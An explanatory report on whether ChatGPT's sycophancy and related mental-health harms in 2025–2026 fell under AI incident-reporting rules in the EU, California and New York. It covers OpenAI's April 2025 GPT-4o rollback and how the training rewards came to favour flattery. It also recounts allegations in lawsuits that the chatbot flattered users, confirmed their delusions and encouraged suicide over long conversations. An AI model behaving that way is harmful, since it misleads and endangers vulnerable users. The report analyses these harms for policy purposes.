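# Chatbot sycophancy and mental-health harm in 2025: were they reportable incidents?

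## What is an incident report, and why did the chatbot harms of 2025 test the idea?

An incident report is a notice from a company, a professional or a member of the public telling an outside body that a product has caused harm or nearly done so. Aviation and medicine have long relied on such reports, and governments have more recently extended the practice to cybersecurity. The main benefit is that regulators can learn about dangers nobody had thought to list in advance, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explained to the state's governor.

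Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have now written reporting duties for artificial intelligence, and the chatbot harms of 2025 are a difficult case for these rules. That year, users and bereaved families alleged that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had validated delusions or suicidal thoughts over weeks or months of conversation. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that spring, acknowledging that the update had made it too agreeable. So the behaviour recurred, and OpenAI knew about it. Whether anyone had to report it as an incident depends on the wording of the rules.

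### Sycophancy, and how training can produce it

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A chatbot that confirms a correct sum is not being sycophantic, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model goes along with a claim or self-assessment that it should have corrected. Sycophancy can leave a student with a wrong homework answer, and it can confirm the delusion of a user who believes that aircraft are following him.

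Sycophancy comes partly from how developers finish training a chatbot. They show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will tend to score such answers higher, and the chatbot will learn to give them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that reward models sometimes scored it higher.

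Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this stage of training makes a model more sycophantic. If a question contains a false belief, and the model agrees with it in a share p of its answers before this training, then light training pressure β raises that share by roughly β · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting). The model therefore agrees more often whenever agreeing earns a higher average reward than correcting, but the increase is small if it almost never agreed before.

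People's preference for agreeable answers may be slight, though. In three public collections of human choices, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people chose the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where agreement was the right response. Human approval can produce sycophancy, but it is probably not the only cause. A chatbot's memory of its user may also contribute. When the same team placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 models.

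### The parts of a reporting regime

An incident reporting regime is a set of binding or voluntary rules that specify which events to report, who reports them, to whom and how soon.

The trigger is the condition that makes an event reportable, and most disputes about coverage are about the trigger. Some triggers require harm that has already happened, while others include near misses. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) wrote that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires actual harm, while the "critical safety incident" in SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, also covers some deception by a model before anyone is harmed.

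A trigger usually includes a severity threshold, below which nobody has to file a report. Bommasani and colleagues favoured starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because regimes elsewhere have been overwhelmed by trivial reports. Sidhu and colleagues also recorded the opposing argument that harms too slight to notice one at a time can be severe in aggregate. This disagreement matters a great deal for chatbots, since a single flattering answer falls below almost any threshold.

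Businesses typically have a duty to report incidents, while users and the public can choose to. With a chatbot, neither the company nor the family can easily write a full report alone, because the company may never learn what happened to the person after the conversations, and the family may never see what was said in them. It also matters who receives the report, because a health regulator, an emergency-management office and a volunteer-run database will each do something different with the same facts.

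Deadlines vary with the harm. The AI Act sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, and SB 53 allows fifteen days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Regimes also differ in whether they let the public see the reports. NASA keeps aviation safety reports confidential, on the theory that people admit more in private. But when reports are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether a company reported at all. Incidents can go unreported even when reporting is mandatory, and Bommasani and colleagues cited evidence of low compliance with the duty to report adverse reactions to vaccines.

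### Reports, alerts and disclosures

People often run together three things that a chatbot company might do when it learns of trouble.

A report about the product's behaviour goes to an authority or a body that collects such reports, to protect future users. It describes what the model did, which version did it, and what resulted.

An alert about a user in danger goes to someone who can reach that user or a potential victim. OpenAI's models, for example, notify law enforcement when conversations suggest "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to company posts summarised in Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026). In May 2026 the company added a feature that lets ChatGPT contact another person if the user reports suicidal intent, according to Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*, a Ukrainian news report. Such an alert may save a life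 without informing any regulator of how the model behaved. Some plaintiffs fault OpenAI for failing to warn the police about school shooters. Their complaint is about alerts, so a rule that satisfied them would not by itself produce any reports on the product.

Disclosing a known limitation is different again, because the disclosure has no official recipient or deadline and need not mention anyone who was harmed. A known limitation is a fault that the developer has acknowledged but continues to ship. It is usually described in the release notes or in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's testing and weaknesses. OpenAI promised in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) to explain known limitations whenever it announced an update to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that the original system card for GPT-5, the successor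 to GPT-4o, noted unfinished work on conversations about mental and emotional distress.

Some documents are borderline cases. The programmer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first post about the April update thin but was pleased with the longer one that followed. He said it read like a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug" (Willison, 2025). The longer post does include a chronology, causes and fixes. But OpenAI decided what went into it, and no authority had a duty to read it or the power to ask for more.

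### Why a slow, widespread harm fits badly

An aircraft accident has a time, a place and a list of the people hurt. Reporting rules depend on these facts to determine when a deadline starts, what an investigation covers, and what a regulator counts as one accident.

Some AI definitions also assume that an incident is sudden. The AIAAC Repository, a public collection of AI controversies, defines one as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a looser definition that includes "an event, circumstance or series of events", which could cover something that develops slowly. Bommasani and colleagues described reporting systems in general as a way to watch for "unexpected risks", but it is hard to call a fault unexpected when its maker has already written about it publicly.

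Much of the harm people alleged against ChatGPT was chronic, meaning that it built up over many conversations or many users, with no single moment of failure. Fortune (2025) reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, describe "months and thousands of interactions" in their complaint. It is unclear which of those interactions would be the incident. The European Commission's reporting template has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues noted that it defines none of them, so the "end" could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The start date is no clearer when the alleged harm built up over months.

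The April 2025 update was live for less than a week, so it looks like the bounded event that the rules need, but even a perfect report on it would have covered neither Adam Raine's death nor Alice Carrier's. Raine died on 11 April, according to Newswav's *Parents sue OpenAI over California teen's death*, two weeks before the update reached all users. Carrier, a 19-year-old whose mother has also sued, died in July, more than two months after OpenAI had withdrawn it. If the allegations are right, the update was the best-known episode of a behaviour that also occurred before and after it.

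Scale makes counting incidents harder. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI claimed 700 million weekly users that August, so 0.15% is about a million people a week.

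These are rough figures. OpenAI warned that its detection system produces false positives, that the categories overlap and that the estimates may change materially. More importantly, the figures count users in apparent distress, not harms that ChatGPT caused, and many of those users would have been in distress without a chatbot. Requiring one report for each such user would produce more reports than anyone could read, mostly about people whom the product had not hurt, while accepting one report for the whole behaviour might leave the individual deaths unreported. Sidhu and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or that one model spreads across many people, is one incident or many.

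Harms that develop slowly can still be reported. Medicines can also cause gradual harm, and regulators handle this by collecting individual cases and looking for patterns, or by requiring companies to file counts or rates at regular intervals instead of reporting each event, which is called periodic reporting. A rule triggered by a death can still set a reporting deadline, because the death has a date even when its causes can't be dated. The harder questions are usually whether the product contributed to the death and whether the company had any way of finding out.

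### Timeline, April 2025 to October 2026

- **24–28 April 2025:** OpenAI rolls out the sycophantic GPT-4o update, completes the rollout on the 25th and begins to withdraw it on the 28th.
- **2 August 2025:** Under the EU AI Act's own timetable, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable general models) must begin reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.
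- **26 August 2025:** Adam Raine's parents file the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, listed as Raine v. OpenAI in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).
- **27 October 2025:** OpenAI publishes its estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or emotional reliance.
- **November 2025:** Seven more suits follow in California state courts, four of them over suicides, according to Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*.
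- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect in California, with its duty to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
- **13 February 2026:** OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT but keeps it available to software developers, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms.
- **27 July 2026:** An EU amending law postpones the duties on high-risk AI systems, those in listed sensitive uses, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
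- **16 October 2026:** IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) covers three further suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Four questions for each regime

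A regime can miss a case for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too. Four questions help to tell the reasons apart.

1. Was it in force? Adam Raine died almost four months before the AI Act's duty on the most capable models began, and more than eight months before SB 53 took effect. A law cannot have failed to catch what came before it.
2. Did its text cover the harm? This means reading the trigger and the severity threshold against a suicide, a psychotic episode or a long delusion, and checking whether the company and the model fell within the rule at all.
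3. Did it matter that the behaviour was already known? In drug and device safety the term is expectedness: whether the product's documentation already describes the harm. Prior knowledge might excuse a company from reporting, change the form or speed of the report, or make no difference.
4. Would anyone outside have seen the report? If a filing stays between a company and an agency, families, doctors and researchers learn nothing from it directly, and they cannot tell a confidential report from no report.

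## What did OpenAI admit about GPT-4o, and how did it classify the problem?

OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that it had released an update to GPT-4o despite doubts among its own testers, and that its release process had no test for sycophancy. It promised that behavior problems like this could block future launches, as safety risks already did. It did not promise to report such problems to anyone outside the company once a product was in use.

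### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By the 26th its chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (internet slang for flattery), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Many of the examples that spread online were comic, such as one cited in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), in which ChatGPT called a deliberately absurd business idea genius. Others were more worrying. ChatGPT also encouraged a user posing as someone with an eating disorder, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

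Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. A new system prompt takes effect quickly but changes a model's answers less than further training does, as OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later explained. On 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that it was sycophantic too. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. Altman had already complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying",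 but by going back further OpenAI would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that it had also adjusted the system prompt "for the model that remained in production", which fits this account.

The rollback removed the worst version but left a milder form of the same behaviour in the product. GG was probably also the default when Adam Raine died on 11 April, though the timing alone can't show that it contributed to his death.

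### How the training rewarded flattery

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. These might reflect whether an answer is correct, whether users like it, or whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave. When the signals favor different answers, the weight OpenAI gives each one determines which answer scores highest.

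The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI concluded that this signal and the update's other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This can happen even if nobody changes the primary signal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer at 0.6 and a flattering one at 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9.

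- If the thumbs signal carries 10% of the weight, the candid answer totals 0.59 and the flattering one 0.45, so training favours candour.
- If the thumbs signal carries 40%, the totals are 0.56 and 0.60, and training favours flattery.

With these scores, the switch happens at a weight of one third. At that point, in the formula from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, the average reward for agreeing overtakes the average reward for correcting.

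OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The update had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company thought that together they might have made the model more sycophantic. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that staff had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Outsiders can't easily choose between these versions because OpenAI's post doesn't give the weights or separate results for each change.

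### The review that passed the update

OpenAI ran several checks on the update before release. Its offline evaluations, fixed sets of test prompts covering areas such as maths, coding and personality, "generally looked good". Its A/B tests, in which a small share of users try the new version and OpenAI compares their reactions and usage, also generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some thought it "felt" slightly off.

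None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The A/B tests were probably misleading. If people like being flattered, a flattering model will do well in a test of what people like. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The liking for flattery that had distorted the training signal therefore also produced a favourable test result.

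That left OpenAI with good numbers and uneasy testers, and it went with the numbers. It later called this "the wrong call".

It is less clear what the testers had warned about. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, apparently before the launch decision. Both accounts could be true if this discussion took place outside the formal testing. Whether staff raised the problem before launch matters for any reporting rule that depends on what a company expected.

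Neither account shows that anyone predicted this update would endanger vulnerable users, but there had been warning signs about the chatbot more generally. In March, Altman and other executives received a series of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that the emails alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

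### A safety matter before launch, a product matter afterwards

Before this episode, the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to block a launch covered a fairly narrow definition of safety. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. No release test covered sycophancy.

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic behaviour "can raise safety concerns", and it named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even where the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

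OpenAI promised to communicate better after a launch by announcing even subtle updates and explaining their known limitations, so that users could understand "the good and the bad". Software companies handle product quality this way: they fix the bug, publish an explanation and write better release notes. OpenAI never put it in these terms, but in effect it treated sycophancy as a safety issue when deciding whether to release a model and as a product issue once people were using it.

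The labels on OpenAI's website are weak evidence for the same conclusion, since a web editor may have picked them without much thought. A copy saved by Longterm Wiki shows the company's first post on the rollback, dated 29 April, under "Product", and OpenAI filed the longer post there too. It filed an August post about users in crisis under both "Safety" and "Product", and its October figures on distressed users under "Safety" alone.

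OpenAI's two posts on the rollback do not mention a report to any authority, and neither does the New York Times investigation. OpenAI called the episode an "issue" and a "miss", and did not use the word "incident". This is only weak evidence that it filed nothing, since a confidential report would leave no public trace. Neither the AI Act's reporting duty for the most capable models nor SB 53 was in force yet. It is unclear whether OpenAI logged the episode internally as an incident, but its staff responded as if it were one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them gathering in an impromptu war room on the Monday.

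Even if OpenAI had wanted to report the problem, it would have had trouble saying who was affected. At the time, its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, "as required by law", child exploitation material, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI could have described how the model behaved, but it had no count of the users in distress who had encountered that behaviour.

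### What OpenAI had acknowledged earlier

Some OpenAI employees had worried about emotionally vulnerable users since before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back presented risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her remark was about chatbots built for engagement in general, so it is not evidence about the April update.

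OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024) reported that during early testing, the company had seen users talk to the model as though they had formed a bond with it. One had said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI judged that these cases appeared benign but called for further study.

The card's passage on emotional reliance appears under "Societal impacts", separate from the "observed safety challenges", where OpenAI described each risk with its mitigation and, where applicable, test results. OpenAI gave neither a mitigation nor a measurement for emotional reliance. The model did get a perfect score for avoiding unsafe answers about self-harm, but that test seems to have mainly checked whether it refused requests for instructions. A model could pass it while still agreeing with a user's despair or delusions for months.

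OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people they recruited to use it daily. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused the poor outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more.

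### The August 2025 admission about long conversations

The most important admission came on 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. The company wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent, but after many messages give an answer that violated its safeguards.

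This fault differs from the one in the April update. A safeguard that weakens over hundreds of messages could fail even in a model with no special tendency to flatter, and there is no reason to think that withdrawing HH fixed this problem. It also best matches the chronic harm that families have alleged.

OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time", which implies it knew before the day of the lawsuit, although the post does not give a date. OpenAI also made two smaller admissions in the post: the classifier that should block dangerous content sometimes underestimated its severity, and ChatGPT could subtly reinforce a dangerous belief, such as a sleepless user's conviction that they were invincible and could drive around the clock.

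OpenAI added that it was not then reporting self-harm cases to the police in order to protect privacy, though it might report threats to other people. The post describes no equivalent procedure for reporting the model's failures to a regulator.

### How many people do the October figures describe?

At 800 million weekly users, the number that Hill and Valentino-DeVries used, the percentages that OpenAI published in October 2025 work out as follows.

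| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, so the total lies somewhere between 1.2 million people a week, with complete overlap, and about 2.96 million, with none.

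False positives could greatly inflate these numbers because, as OpenAI noted, even an accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged just one unaffected user in 2,000 as showing signs of psychosis or mania, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms a week, most of the 560,000. The post doesn't include a false-positive rate, so nobody outside the company can correct for this. The system will also miss some people who are unwell, which could make the count too low.

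The estimates also come too late to describe the worst period. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. There is no comparable figure for the spring, when HH and GG were in use. A weekly rate also can't be converted into a yearly one without knowing whether the same people show these signs every week.

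How many people in distress received a harmful answer would matter most to a regulator. Estimating this requires knowing how many people were in distress and how often ChatGPT answered them badly. OpenAI published an estimate of the number of people, but for bad answers in ordinary use it published only how much the rate fell, which was 65% for mental-health conversations and for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% of answers to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

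Even that figure would not show how many people were harmed as a result. By then, The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. The reporters' count leaves out cases they didn't hear about, and OpenAI's estimates count distress rather than harm, so the true number of people harmed could lie almost anywhere between the two.

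### Measuring sycophancy after April

OpenAI started publishing measurements of sycophancy. In its GPT-5 system card of August 2025, GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a test where lower is better, and the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early measurements on live traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal while training GPT-5. A model trained to do well on one sycophancy score will probably do well on similar ones, so the test may overstate the improvement.

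The same card shows a gap in OpenAI's May promise. OpenAI released GPT-5 before finishing its benchmarks for emotional dependency and mental distress. When it later ran new tests on the 15 August version of GPT-5, the model gave acceptable answers in only 27% of the test cases involving delusions, psychosis or mania, and in 51% of those involving emotional reliance. The 3 October version reached 93% and 98%, respectively.

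OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a low starting score was expected, and the failure rate in ordinary use was certainly much lower. Still, GPT-5 had been the default for weeks before OpenAI had a test for this weakness, much as had happened with sycophancy in April.

Psychiatrists and psychologists working with OpenAI also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. They judged that its October version gave 39% fewer undesirable answers in difficult mental-health conversations and 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide, and they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health issues. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI claimed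 more than 95% reliability on its own set of challenging long conversations. That figure may measure only whether each answer was safe, in which case the model could score well and still miss the patterns Vasan described.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was still available several months after these findings. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The company was therefore selling access to a model that was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement on OpenAI's own test. That makes GPT-4o a clear example of a known limitation. By October, however, OpenAI was reducing the risk by rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models.

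OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It explained that newer models now had the warmth and creative strengths that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). It did not present the decision as a safety measure. OpenAI did not specify the total number of users, but if it was around 800 million, 0.1% would be about 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were in revolt, partly because they found the newer model cold.

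OpenAI has continued to test for these problems. It made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints and told users that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a copy of the notice in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum. The website AI Productivity reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking, a 2026 model, did better than every earlier model in its series on OpenAI's mental health evaluations. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that its newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from real use, including severe cases where the danger emerges from the wider context of a conversation.

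These are mostly OpenAI's own comparisons of one model with another. The company warned in October 2025 that its future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones because its methods would keep changing. The newer models are probably safer for people in distress, but these results don't show how often ChatGPT still fails them.

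## What do the lawsuits allege, and how strong is the evidence of harm?

The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT made users dependent on it, confirmed their delusions and, in some cases, encouraged them to end their lives. Chat logs can show much of what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether the person would have been safe without it. Most of the cases will probably depend on that question. In December 2026, families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

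Most public information about individual conversations comes from complaints written by the plaintiffs' lawyers. The accounts below are allegations unless a court or OpenAI has confirmed them.

### The first case, and those that followed

In October 2024 Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful-death suit of this kind in the United States, against Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of talking to a character on the company's service, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional roles. Two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, represented her.

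In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a plaintiff's claims for defective design and failure to warn proceed. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by defence lawyers, describes that question as still open. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because the judge accepted that the app was a product where a claim concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it, but a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true. The parties settled before anyone tested those facts. The ruling therefore shows that such a claim can survive a first challenge, but it is not evidence that a chatbot caused a death.

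The main cases since then are as follows.

| Case | Alleged harm | Filed |
|---|---|---|
| Raine v. OpenAI | Suicide of Adam Raine, 16 | 26 August 2025 |
| Shamblin, Fox, Lacey and Enneking v. OpenAI | Suicides of four users aged 17 to 48 | 6 November 2025 |
| Madden, Brooks and Irwin v. OpenAI | Delusions in three surviving users aged 30 to 48 | 6 November 2025 |
| First County Bank v. OpenAI | Killing of Suzanne Adams, 83, by her son | 11 December 2025 |
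| Lyons v. OpenAI | Suicide of that son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | December 2025 |
| Gavalas v. Google | Suicide of Jonathan Gavalas after conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot | 2026 |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Misleading claims about safety | June 2026 |
| Lines v. OpenAI | Manic delusion and suicide attempt of Michael Lines, 34 | 1 July 2026 |
| Madison family's suit against OpenAI | Suicide of Christian Madison, 29 | July 2026 |
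| Eight separate state suits against OpenAI | Deceptive marketing and danger to public health | 14 October 2026 |
| Habib, Hill and Works v. OpenAI | Suicide of Mathias Habib, 15, and psychosis in two surviving users | October 2026 |

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve of the California cases into a single proceeding (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, but Adam Raine's father and the bank acting for Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over, so the oldest case had to wait for the newer ones.

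The proceeding had grown to about two dozen suits by July 2026, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Swift expected the litigation to last for years. For the first eight cases alone, the plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated they would need to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

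These numbers can make the allegations seem independently confirmed when they are not. When the lawyers asked to have the cases grouped, they described all eight early cases in nearly identical words, as involving harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder". They used that phrase even for Adam Raine, whose parents mainly describe a boy who confided suicidal thoughts. The lawyers had to show that the cases were alike, so they had good reason to play down the differences. A regulator counting psychotic episodes could not rely on those summaries.

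### Adam Raine

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024 as a study aid, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents allege that the conversations became more personal until the chatbot was acting as his "confidant and therapist". They also allege that it validated his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his own life. He died on 11 April 2025.

The part of the complaint that matters most for incident reporting is about what OpenAI's systems recorded. According to Bloomberg Government, the Raines allege that the company could have identified and stopped dangerous conversations and flagged messages for human review. They point out that it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material. Their lawyers counted 377 of Adam's messages that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged for self-harm. If that count is right, OpenAI had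 a detailed record of the danger months before anyone sued, though the flags don't show that any employee read the messages.

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its reply, it blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (quoted from NBC News in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). It also told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

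Both sides could be right about the logs, because a model can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI has admitted that almost exactly this failure occurs in long conversations. That makes "unforeseeable" the weakest claim in its defence, although OpenAI may have learned of the problem only after Adam's death.

### Michael Lines

Michael Lines had a traumatic brain injury and was later diagnosed with bipolar disorder. He alleges that his conversations with GPT-4o in 2025 turned a manic episode into a delusion lasting weeks, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm*. He says the chatbot agreed that he was Jesus Christ, later posed as a divine being itself, and encouraged him when he told it he wanted to end his life. He attempted suicide and survived because law enforcement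 officers found him.

Lines claims that ChatGPT made his existing illness much more dangerous, and that OpenAI knew about the illness because he had repeatedly told the chatbot that he was taking medication for it.

A hospital knows about a diagnosis once a patient tells a nurse, but when a user tells a chatbot, possibly no person ever sees the message. The words are stored on the company's servers, and perhaps in the model's memory of the user. A court that accepted Lines's argument would treat OpenAI as knowing about the condition of every user who had mentioned one. Any reporting rule whose deadline starts when a company becomes aware of harm would also raise the question of whether a company knows what users tell its chatbot.

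OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint. Its spokesperson added, "We train ChatGPT to recognise and respond to signs of mental or emotional distress." Lines wants damages and a court order. The order would make ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm and stop OpenAI from marketing it without safety disclosures, but it would not require OpenAI to report incidents to a regulator.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

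In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. For weeks, according to their estates' lawyers, ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that conspirators were after him. It allegedly told him that he was not crazy, that someone had implanted computer chips in his brain, and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him.

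The deaths led to two lawsuits. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court a few weeks later. OpenAI argued that the federal case should not continue alongside the state one, but Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

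Seeborg was deciding whether two cases could run in parallel, and he made no finding that ChatGPT caused either death. His reasoning still bears on what counts as an incident. One set of conversations allegedly led to one afternoon of violence, but the two deaths raise separate legal questions of cause. A report focused on the user would also have left out Adams, the victim of someone else's delusion.

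As is typical of these cases, Soelberg's history makes it hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed to the harm. The federal complaint itself mentions a divorce in 2018 and a struggle with alcohol. Either might have contributed to his state of mind, but the chatbot might still have made things worse.

### Mathias Habib

The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, differs from the others because his parents say he had no history of mental health problems, and because he died in April 2026, a year after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update.

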